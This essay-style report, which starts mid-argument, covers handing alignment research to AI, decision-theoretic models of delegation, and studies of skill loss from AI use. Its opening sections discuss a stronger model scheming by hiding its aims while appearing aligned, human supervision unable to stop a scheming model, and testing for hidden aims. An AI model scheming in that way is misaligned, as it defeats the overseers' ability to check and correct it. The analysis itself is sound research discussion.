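AI systems might manage that if they could reason about hard conceptual questions as well as capable people do. Each might think 50 times faster than a person. Using 100,000 of them instead of 1,000 human researchers might speed up the work by another factor of 10 to 20, and running them around the clock by a factor of 3. Together, these would make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times faster.

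People could not closely supervise such work without slowing it down. They would have to learn each new technique and develop a feel for it, which is about as hard as doing the research. Better supervision methods, such as having AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, might help, but perhaps only enough for a tenfold speed-up.

On this argument, the company should also hand over to the weakest model that can reason well enough. A stronger model would be better at scheming (hiding its own aims while appearing to share the company's) and might be more likely to do it. Training a stronger model would also take time that the company needs for testing. The company would still have to accept that no human check would stop the weaker model if it were scheming.

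Three months and 25 to 125 years are only illustrative guesses, so the table shows the speed-up needed for different amounts of available time. The last column shows how many years of progress the company could make under close supervision, assuming a tenfold speed-up.

| Time available | Speed-up needed for 25 years of progress | Speed-up needed for 125 years of progress | Progress under close supervision |
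|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 300 | 1,500 | 0.8 years |
| 3 months | 100 | 500 | 2.5 years |
| 12 months | 25 | 125 | 10 years |
| 27 months | 11 | 56 | 22.5 years |

On these figures, people could not quite supervise all the necessary work even with two extra years. The estimate of how much work is needed matters at least as much as the extra time. If ten years' worth of progress were enough, a company with twelve months could do everything under close supervision and would not need a handoff.

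The argument also holds only if almost none of the work has to happen at human speed. If experiments, negotiations and human decisions made up just 1% of 25 years' work, they would take three months, which is all the time the company had. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much slower progress wherever research depends on slow or expensive experiments, so the speed-up is easier to believe for philosophy than for research that requires a laboratory.

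*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that Anthropic may have less than a month of lead to use for alignment research, which is shorter than the argument requires. Supervised work would achieve almost nothing in that time, so a handoff would look more necessary. It would also be more dangerous, because the company could hardly test whether its model was scheming.

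Another weakness is that the argument treats handing off to a scheming model after one month as no worse than doing so after six. In those five months, governments might agree to slow development or the rival might run into trouble, and an early disaster would remove both chances. The argument also assumes that the company's leaders will stay well intentioned. If the chief executive wanted power for himself, AI that was good at strategy would help him get it, and he might be able to remove the safeguards.

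An early handoff therefore makes most sense when the deadline is short and certain, the necessary work would take decades, and the company can tell a sound model from a scheming one. Greenblatt has proposed conditions for deferring to AI safely, but somebody would have to judge whether a system met them. A company that planned to hand over early would need people with excellent judgement until the handoff, and it could not train them in the last three months.

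### What people would do with more time

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to give people more time before AI became much more powerful. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. They wanted people to be able to gain time for dealing with new dangers, improving security and supervising AI more closely, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of giving society time to "harden around these new capability levels".

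Amodei thinks pausing AI development made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would use the time gained from a slower pace to run AI companies more reliably and to work on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and testing. All of this is specialist work, and much of it would fit with postponing everything except alignment. But Amodei also says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would allow more time for public debate. Giving society a say depends on citizens who can weigh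 arguments as well as engineers who can test models.

MacAskill and Moorhouse focus more on decision-makers, who could respond more thoughtfully if AI progress were slower. A year or two would be too short to train a new generation of officials, but it might be long enough for current officials to practise using and questioning AI advice if they started at once.

Those who reject a slowdown mostly argue about who would benefit. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. If AI advantages last, a country that slows down alone could lose a great deal. This objection is weaker against a joint slowdown that both sides can verify. The employees who signed the July statement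 already accepted that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that companies can do so and regards Anthropic's safety standards as badly inadequate. If he is right, a year or two of well-run research might not be enough, and the case for a longer delay would be stronger.

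### Which decisions can wait

The sorting below applies these considerations to particular decisions, assuming that much better AI will arrive within several years. If that takes decades, far fewer of these decisions can wait.

| Decision | Can it wait for better AI? | Human skill needed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Which molecules to investigate as future drugs | Largely, if AI will soon search much faster | Running trials and interpreting the results |
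| How to regulate advanced nanotechnology | Mostly | A few specialists who can recognise early warning signs |
| How to govern other star systems | Yes, if countries first agree not to send probes | Negotiating the agreement and checking that countries keep it |
| Which autonomous weapons to allow | No, because governments are already setting norms | Military, legal and moral judgement |
| How to stop a small group from seizing power with AI | No, because the danger may come before superintelligence | Designing institutions and noticing abuses of power |
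| How rival states should share the benefits of AI | No, if the bargain depends on not knowing who will win | Diplomacy and judging whether promises are credible |
| When an AI company should stop checking its AI's research | Only while the company has a lead or its rivals slow down too | Testing for hidden aims and judging difficult reasoning |
| Whether to release a gene drive on the island | Partly | Ecology, negotiation and the ability to question a forecast |

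Even decisions that can wait often need some work now. AI might propose a thousand promising drugs in a week, but if hospitals had lost the staff who run clinical trials, patients could still wait years for the drugs. Similarly, the final rules for nanotechnology can be left until later, but specialists are needed now to notice if the technology arrives earlier than expected.

The island's minister can divide her decision in the same way. She may be able to leave the release until AI can predict its effects better, though people will go on dying of malaria while she waits. Her ecologists have to record what the bats and fish eat before any released mosquitoes arrive, because nobody will be able to measure it afterwards. She also has to negotiate with the neighbouring country before it acts next summer, preferably while neither government knows which would suffer more if the insects died out.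 And if she wants to have new ecologists in four years who can question an AI's forecast, the ministry has to start training them this year.

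## When delegating is rational, and what it does to skill

If the minister trains new ecologists this year, she is assuming that their judgement will still be useful in four years. By then an AI system may forecast so much better that she would do best to let it decide. Philosophers and economists have built models of when such delegation is rational. Some models treat the person's ability as fixed. In others, ability changes with use, and a person can gain each time she delegates but still end up worse off than when she started.

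### Accuracy, alignment and reach

People already delegate to agents who don't share all their aims. Many investors would rather not pay a financial adviser's fees, but they use one because he knows more than they do. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, start from cases like this and compare three properties of an agent. Accuracy is how well its beliefs match the facts. Value alignment is how closely its aims match those of the person who delegates. Reach is the range of options and problems open to it.

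On the island, an accurate AI system would correctly forecast what happens to the bats. An aligned one would weigh the bats against human lives as the islanders do. One with greater reach might design a gene drive that dies out after a few generations, which none of the ministry's ecologists could do.

The person is unsure about all three properties and has to decide using her best estimate of each. Herrmann and colleagues assume that she and the agent both update their beliefs by the rules of probability and choose whatever has the highest expected value. They accept that real AI systems rarely behave like this, but argue that if broad delegation to an ideal agent is hard to justify, broad delegation to an opaque one will be harder still.

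### Trusting an agent with every decision

Suppose the agent has the same aims and options as the person, so that only their beliefs differ. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she should be willing to let it make any decision at all exactly when she totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some size, she expects it to be at least that size too. In symbols, where E stands for expected value and the upright bar means "given that":

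E_person[*X* | E_agent(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*

Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world, *a* and *b*, which the person thinks equally likely. The agent gives the true state a probability of 0.8 if it is *a* and 0.9 if it is *b*. One bet pays 1 in state *a* and loses 1 in state *b*, and a second bet does the reverse. To the person, both bets have an expected value of 0.

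In state *a*, the agent values the first bet at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the second at −0.6, so it picks the first. In state *b*, it values the first at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the second at 0.8, so it picks the second. It chooses correctly both times, and delegating is worth 1.

The agent is never certain, but it leans towards the truth in both states, which is enough for total trust in this case. It may still miss an opportunity. It would refuse a bet that wins 1 in state *a* and loses 5 in state *b*, even in state *a*, because its expected payoff would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The person would have refused as well, so she loses nothing by delegating.

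Overconfidence is more dangerous than caution. Suppose an AI system always reports 90% confidence in its answer about whether a release is safe, but is right only 60% of the time. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, its answer is still better than a coin toss. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 5, the system goes ahead because it calculates an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, when the true value is 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. If the minister knows how overconfident the system is, she could sensibly let it make decisions with balanced stakes and keep the lopsided ones for herself.

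Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's aims differ too. Write *u* for the person's values and *V* for the agent's, and suppose she learns exactly what the agent believes and wants. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision only if the following holds for every pair of actions *x* and *y*, whatever the agent turns out to be like:

if E_person[*u*(*x*) | the agent's beliefs and values] > E_person[*u*(*y*) | the same], then E_agent[*V*(*x*)] > E_agent[*V*(*y*)]

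The agent would have to prefer every action that she would prefer once she knew what it believed and preferred. It also follows that the agent can't think one event more likely than another if she would think it less likely after learning the agent's judgment. Herrmann and colleagues call this near-perfect alignment.

The proof supposes that the person and the agent would disagree about *x* and *y* in one situation. Someone could then offer a choice that leads to *x* or *y* in that situation and makes no difference in any other. The agent would choose *y*, but the person would have done better with *x*, so she should not have delegated that decision. The condition is so strict because "every decision" includes the ones that expose each disagreement.

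The proof also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. The agent in the two-state example isn't certain, because in state *a* it gives a 20% chance to state *b*, where it would have different beliefs. That is why it can earn total trust without agreeing with the person about everything.

No government will ever face every conceivable decision, but a handoff comes closer to that case than letting a system choose the date of one release. The theorem shows only that a promise to delegate every decision allows almost no misalignment, so it doesn't establish how much a handoff could tolerate.

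### Delegating one kind of decision

A person can be right to delegate a single kind of decision to an agent she disagrees with. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, she thinks rain is 50% likely and will have to accept or refuse a bet that pays 1 − *x* if it rains and costs *x* if it doesn't. She doesn't yet know *x*. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is badly underconfident, and believes it will certainly rain if the agent's figure is 60% and certainly stay dry if it is 40%.

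The table shows what she can expect for three values of *x*. It also includes the option of hearing the agent's forecast and then deciding for herself.

| *x* | Decide alone | Delegate | Hear the forecast, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, so she should let the agent handle these bets. They would still disagree about some. At *x* = 0.9, an agent that thinks rain is 60% likely refuses a bet that she would be sure of winning. The published version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the disagreement is about facts, since the two share values.

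An ecologist does best if she can hear the AI's forecast and correct it, which requires her to know how the AI tends to go wrong. She gets no practice at that if she always lets the AI decide.

For agents with different aims, Herrmann and colleagues offer a scoring rule and several examples, but no theorem about single kinds of decision. The rule weights the losses from wrong choices by how often each choice is likely to come up. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. Bob can look in another box first, which rules out one of the wrong values, but opening Alice's box gives him either 4 more than she gets or 3 less. In another, the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Bob again rules out one wrong value, but he weighs each sum by its square root, so losing $400 seems to him only four times as bad as losing $25.

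Alice's average payoff works out as follows.

| Contents of the box | Alice decides | Bob decides, with Alice's aims | Bob decides, with his own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3 or 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| −400, 25, 100 or 225 | 0.00 | 29.17 | 22.92 |

With the first box, Alice should decide for herself, because she loses slightly more from Bob's different aims than she gains from his better information. With the second, he sometimes opens a box that she would have left shut, but she still gains about 23 dollars on average by letting him choose. Herrmann and colleagues still recommend delegating when she pays him a fee of 50 dollars, but she would then lose money on average, even if she paid only when he opened the box. Their general point holds only if the fee is below about 23 dollars.

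The options available to a delegate can matter as much as its accuracy. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but she can choose among three boxes and he can also open two better ones. She averages 0.67 per decision and he averages 1.90, so she would gain by delegating as long as he kept less than 1.23 per decision. Extra options can also cause harm, because an AI system might be able to manipulate people or might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that its owner would never have faced.

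In all these examples, delegating doesn't change how well Alice judges boxes. Herrmann and colleagues also simulate a person who repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and learns from the results which works better, but her own ability stays fixed there too. If her ability fell each time she delegated, her own decisions would keep getting worse, and she would wrongly take this as evidence that she had been right to delegate.

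### When the temptation alone does harm

In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher whose skill is either low or high and can change. In each period she chooses between a short project, which yields a payoff of 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long one, which yields more but only in the next period. A skilled researcher always succeeds. An unskilled one succeeds more often with AI, but she can become skilled only by working without it.

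If a worker has no trouble sticking to a plan, access to AI can't reduce the average value of her career as she judges it. She can still do everything she could do before, so she will use AI only if she prefers the result. She may choose to remain unskilled in order to succeed sooner, but only if she values that success more than the skill.

This changes if resisting temptation is itself costly. Fudenberg and Levine subtract a self-control cost from her payoff in each period:

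cost = *α*(*τ* − *r*)²

Here *τ* is the largest immediate payoff she could get, *r* is the immediate payoff of what she actually does, and *α* measures how hard she finds it to resist temptation. AI raises *τ* whether or not she uses it.

Suppose that AI raises an unskilled researcher's chance of success from 40% to 80%, that the long project is worth 1.5 after discounting for the delay, and that *α* is 0.6. Without AI, she values the long project at 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.504 and the short one at 0.4, so she chooses the long one. Once AI is available, doing the long project without it is worth only 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.216, and doing the short one without it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.304. If she still works without AI, she now picks the short project, so the availability of AI lowers her payoff for the period by 0.2 even though she doesn't use it.

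The next table gives the average value of her career using these figures. The weight on the future is how much she values the next period relative to this one. The value of the long project stays at 1.5.

| Weight on the future | Self-control cost (*α*) | Value without AI | Value with AI available | What she does when AI is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | Ignores it and becomes skilled |
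| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Ignores it, but starts with the short project |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.23 | 1.23 | Ignores it and becomes skilled |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.82 | Uses it and stays unskilled |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.14 | 1.20 | Uses it and stays unskilled |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.82 | Uses it and stays unskilled |

AI can make a researcher worse off only when self-control takes effort. In that case, a fairly patient researcher is worse off with AI, and at a weight of 0.7 it also stops her from ever becoming skilled. The most impatient researcher still gains a little from AI, because she places so little value on what she would have learned.

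She switches to the short project because the difficulty of resisting temptation rises with the square of the temptation, so each further increase is harder to resist than the last. If the difficulty rose in a straight line, AI would make both ways of working without it worse by the same amount. She would still be worse off, but she would not change projects.

AI can also lead someone to learn a skill. A skilled researcher faces more temptation than an unskilled one because she could always collect a certain payoff at once, so some people would rather stay unskilled. AI adds temptation for the unskilled too, which may lead these people to learn. Fudenberg and Levine point out that this does not make the researcher happier, since she acquires the skill only because staying unskilled has become less pleasant.

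They conclude that training rules and staged access to AI could help beginners learn. However, their model assumes that a skilled person working alone does better than one using AI. If AI surpassed skilled people too, the researcher would have no reason to learn to improve her own output, and the case for training her would depend on other uses her skill might have, such as standing in when the AI fails.

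### Gaining every period and ending lower

Experts use AI too in the model of Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*. A worker with skill *S* who uses AI for a share *u* of her work produces:

output = (1 − *u*)*S* + (*A* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

*A* is what the AI contributes whoever uses it, and *β* measures how much more it contributes in skilled hands. *γ* reflects the fact that people delegate the easiest tasks first, so each further task brings less. Skill then changes according to a second equation, in which *S*_max is the worker's full potential and *κ* is the speed of change:

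change in skill = *κ*[*S*_max(1 − *u*) − *S*]

A worker who uses AI for half her work will eventually have half the skill she could have had.

Take an ecologist at her full potential of 1, and let *A*, *β* and *γ* all equal 1. Using AI then adds *u* − *u*² to her output, whatever her skill. The gain is largest, at 0.25, if she uses AI for half her work. Suppose *κ* is 0.3 and she does this in every period because she considers only the present.

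| Period | Her output if she put the AI aside | Her output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.75 |

AI adds 0.25 to her output in every period, but from the third period on she produces less than the 1.00 she produced before she had it. By the sixth, her cumulative output is lower than if she had never used AI. A manager who compared her work with and without AI in the sixth period would find that it helped as much as it did in the first. He would notice the loss only by comparing her with a colleague who had never used AI, or with her old records.

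Stopping is also unattractive by then. If she stopped using the AI in period six, her output would immediately fall from 0.83 to 0.58. It would not overtake what she would have produced with AI until the third period after stopping, and she would not make up the lost output until the sixth.

Skill can decline even when a person, unlike this ecologist, considers the future. Caosun and Aral work out how much AI a person would use if she knew exactly how her skill would fade, and find that she may still accept permanently lower output in return for the early gains. They call this steady-state loss. The loss becomes what they call the augmentation trap when someone else controls her use of AI, or ignores benefits that her skill brings her elsewhere, and she ends up worse off than if nobody had adopted AI.

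*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends their model to whole organisations. It uses a yearly discount rate of 0.33 for a manager whose superiors judge him over three years, and 0.10 for the worker. These rates give the following results for the same ecologist.

| Who decides how much AI she uses | Share of work | Output at first | Output in the long run | Total value to her, discounted at 0.10 |
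|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| She does, looking ahead | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| Her manager does | 26% | 1.19 | 0.93 | 9.97 |
| Someone who ignores the future | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 |

She comes out slightly ahead if she decides, but ends up barely in the trap if her manager does. The size of these losses depends on numbers that nobody has measured well yet, especially how fast skill fades. Experiments that take the AI away can help measure this.

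### Workers who start with different skill

When *β* is 1, AI helps everyone equally. When *β* is low, AI contributes about the same amount whoever uses it, so beginners gain more from it than experts do. Caosun and Aral find that workers can then diverge permanently, with experienced workers reaching their full potential and less experienced ones losing all their skill.

For example, suppose that *β* is 0, *A* is 0.6 and *γ* is 0.2, and that two recruits each use the amount of AI that maximises their output today. One has a skill of 0.3 and the other 0.4, out of a potential of 1. The weaker recruit uses AI for 75% of her work and gets too little practice to maintain even a skill of 0.3. As her skill falls, she relies on AI more, until she uses it for everything. The stronger recruit uses AI for 50% of her work and gets enough practice to improve, so she uses it less over time and eventually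 stops using it.

The turning point is a skill of one third. In the long run, the stronger recruit produces 1.0 on her own, while the weaker one produces 0.4 with AI and nothing without it. At the start, however, AI helps the weaker recruit more, raising output from 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the stronger recruit. An employer who judged AI by these first-month gains would think it was closing the gap.

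Other models produce a similar split for different reasons. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), the split can appear when AI is unreliable and people differ in how well they handle its mistakes.

### Reasoning and knowledge that support each other

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* tracks two broad mental capacities, fluid reasoning (coping with new problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), rather than the skills of a particular job. Each supports the other, because people learn by reasoning and reason better when they know more. AI can strengthen or weaken these links, and its effect grows as it becomes more capable.

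Suppose AI makes reasoning harder to sustain but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the harm is proportionally larger than the help, both reasoning and knowledge settle at lower levels than they would without AI. If the help is larger, up to about 1.9 times the harm, knowledge rises while reasoning still falls. Above that ratio, people gain enough knowledge that their reasoning improves too. In one worked example on an IQ-like scale, moderate help lowered reasoning by 2.1 points and raised knowledge by 3.4, while stronger help raised reasoning by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2.

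The model also has a tipping point. If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge enough, people no longer have a stable level of both capacities to return to once machines pass a certain capability. As machines approach that threshold, people still recover from temporary setbacks, but more and more slowly.

The researchers chose the strength of AI's effects themselves because there is hardly any long-term data to estimate it from. The tipping point therefore shows that this kind of feedback could cause a sudden loss, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

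### Relearning, and an AI that might not stay

These models mostly make optimistic assumptions about how easily people can relearn a lost skill. In the basic version of Fudenberg and Levine's model, the researcher can become skilled after a single period of unaided work, at any age, and need never lose the skill again. A more general version makes learning uncertain and lets skill decay. Caosun and Aral assume that people regain skill as fast as they lose it, though they say that their results also hold if the two rates differ. In their model, even a worker who has lost all skill can recover it by practising alone. Neither model accounts for whether anyone is left to teach the skill.

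Both models also assume that the AI will always be available and keep working equally well. This assumption matters even where AI permanently raises output. Suppose that *A* in the ecologist's case is 1.5 instead of 1. If she looks ahead, she now uses AI for 37.5% of her work and produces 1.05 in the long run, compared with 1.00 if she had never used it. But when the AI is unavailable, she produces only 0.625. If that happened more than about 11% of the time, she would have been better off never adopting it, ignoring the practice she would get during interruptions.

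The AI might also stay available but become expensive. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people copy their more successful peers. In the model, temporarily low prices can leave people relying on AI after the price goes back up, because they have lost the skills they would need to stop. Two populations with the same average skill and the same number of AI users can also end up at opposite extremes, depending on whether the experts are among the users. To keep the option of working without AI, the island would therefore need to know which of its ecologists still practised, as well as their average skill.

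Wide adoption of AI can also discourage further adoption. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive as more people produce it, which makes unaided work more attractive. A population gets stuck relying on AI only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) also finds the irony of automation that Bainbridge described, in a model of a worker who takes over when the AI breaks down. She learns by working alongside the AI when it works and by doing the task herself when it fails. If *π* is the chance that it works, the share of her missing skill that she can regain in one period is at most proportional to *π*(1 − *π*). That product is 0.25 when the AI works half the time, 0.09 when it works 90% of the time and about 0.01 when it works 99% of the time. A firm that wants to preserve her skill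 must therefore keep her more involved as the AI improves, even though her involvement seems less necessary.

### When one person's skill protects others

The ecologist who uses AI for an eighth of her work weighs only her own output. But she may also notice a dangerous forecast before it reaches people who have never heard of her. Suppose this protection is worth *θ* to them for every unit of her skill. Adding it to Caosun and Aral's model, with the original figures and her own discount rate, gives the best use of AI for everyone together:

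*u* = ½ × [1 − 0.75(1 + *θ*)]

If her skill protects nobody else (*θ* = 0), she should still use AI for 12.5% of this work. That share falls to 5% if *θ* is 0.2, and to zero if *θ* is a third or more. On her own she would still choose 12.5%, because the extra practice would benefit other people but leave her worse off. Her manager would choose 26% for the same reason.

Protection also depends on how many other people have the skill. Suppose the ministry has five ecologists, each with an independent 50% chance of spotting a flaw in an AI forecast. Together they miss about 3% of flaws. If one ecologist loses her skill, they miss about 6%, an increase that hardly seems worth preventing. If four lose it, they miss 50%, and if all five do, they miss every flaw. Each ecologist would be right to say that her own practice makes little difference as long as her colleagues keep up theirs.

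The same figures are also a reason not to ask everyone to stay in practice. Adding a fifth skilled ecologist to a group of four catches only another 3% of flaws, and the fifth might do more good elsewhere. These figures hold only if the ecologists make different mistakes. If all five learned ecology from the same AI system, they might miss the same flaws and together catch few more than one of them would alone.

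A reserve of experts also has to be replenished. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that the economy may come to depend on a few senior experts while nobody trains their replacements. This could happen if automating entry-level tasks stops older workers from passing on their unwritten knowledge, a mechanism described in a 2025 paper by Ide that Fudenberg and Levine cite. Individual firms have little reason to prevent this, because a junior they pay to train can leave for a competitor. If the island wants ecologists who can question a forecast, the ministry may have to pay for practice that neither the ecologists nor their employers would choose on their own.

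## Experiments that test people after AI help is removed

The models of delegation do not determine how fast skill fades. Researchers can measure this only by taking the AI away and testing what people can do alone.

In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, have both groups practise the same tasks, and then test everyone without AI. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of surveys, because in a large enough trial both groups will contain about the same number of people who find reasoning hard.

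However, a gap does not always mean that anyone got worse. If everyone starts at 60%, the people who practise alone improve to 75%, and the AI users stay at 60%, the trial will show a 15-point gap even though nobody lost any skill. That is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test people who already have the skill, both before and after they use AI.

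Researchers often report the size of a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Wrong answers and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three such trials, run online with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems in about thirteen minutes. One group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first twelve problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The comparison group did all fifteen alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so the trial tests what happens after good help, not whether people accept wrong answers from AI.

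On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the comparison group 74% (*d* = 0.45). But this gap depends heavily on the researchers' decision to exclude people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. Weak participants could easily solve three with GPT-5, so the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone excluded would have solved none of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

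Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second trial with 667 people. Everyone took a short pretest before the AI appeared, and the researchers used the results to exclude about one person in eight from each group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, in case people were reacting to a change on the screen. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the comparison group 77% (*d* = 0.20). In a third trial, 201 people answered reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. The AI group got 76% right and the comparison group 89% (*d* = 0.42).

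Participants could skip any question without penalty. The next table separates those who gave up from those who answered incorrectly.

| Trial | Group | Solved | Answered wrongly | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | AI | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| | No AI | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | AI | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| | No AI | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Reading | AI | 76% | 16% | 8% |
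| | No AI | 89% | 10% | 1% |

Giving up accounts for about half of each gap, although the difference in skipping in the second trial could be due to chance. In the reading trial, the researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips.

It matters whether people fail from lack of effort or lack of skill, because the remedies differ. An ecologist who could still find the flaw in a forecast if she tried needs a reason to try, and two hundred deaths a year would give her one. An ecologist who tries and fails needs more practice, and higher stakes won't help her. The participants had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on their answers.

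Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slower than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The trials did not test either explanation. The fraction tests may exaggerate the loss of skill, because one of the three test questions was identical to a practice question, and people who had worked it out a few minutes earlier could partly rely on memory.

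### Four mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer trial, held in real classrooms, with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four ninety-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics.

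One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, a similar chatbot that used teachers' input and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints instead of direct answers.

The plain chatbot raised scores by 48% during practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts that its users then scored 17% lower than the comparison group on an exam where nobody had AI. These percentages are relative, so if the comparison group had averaged 50 out of 100, the plain chatbot's users would have averaged 41.5. The tutoring chatbot largely eliminated this gap in exam scores.

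Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Most practice conversations with it included at least one request for a solution, according to *Designing Against Deskilling*, and the students did not realise they would do worse in the exam. If people can't tell they are learning less, a ministry can't rely on its recruits to ask for more practice when they need it.

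This is stronger evidence about beginners than the online trials, because the students were learning their normal curriculum and had an exam ahead of them. It provides little evidence about experts, because the students were new or nearly new to these topics and mainly lost the chance to learn them.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Never-skilling can also affect people who are already good at their jobs. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write both programs in full on request.

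Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that programmers who had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who didn't (*d* = 0.74). Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding because people need these skills to supervise code that AI writes. The gap was largest in debugging. These results suggest that programmers who let AI write their first Trio programs were less able to check later ones.

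On average, the AI group was not significantly faster. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more as they went | 22 minutes | 35% |
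| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who stayed engaged scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But each row covers only about four people, and they chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Programmers who ask about concepts may be the ones who would have learned most anyway.

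The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may also have encouraged participants to delegate to the AI. Many workplaces also push for speed, so this doesn't necessarily make the result less realistic, but the result might have been weaker if participants had known they were meant to learn Trio.

### Trials that found no clear harm

The fraction trial in *Designing Against Deskilling*, by Sebastian Maier and colleagues, comes closest to repeating Liu's work. Participants did ten practice problems and then six test problems with new numbers. The group that practiced with an ordinary AI assistant solved 62% of the test problems, and the group that practiced without AI solved 65%. The difference was not significant.

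That result does not contradict the earlier one, because the comparison involved only 283 people and its margin of error includes a loss as large as in Liu's second trial. Maier and colleagues also made complete answers a little harder to get, with an assistant that offered guidance first and gave the solution only if someone explicitly asked for it. Fewer than 40% of this group ever asked, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu's second trial said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. The test also used new numbers, so nobody could benefit from remembering a practice question, and this may also explain some of the difference.

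Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no sign that using AI harmed people's performance once they lost access to it. Participants with less education did modestly better afterwards than similar people who had never had the assistant. Like most of these experiments, it used a short follow-up exercise, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

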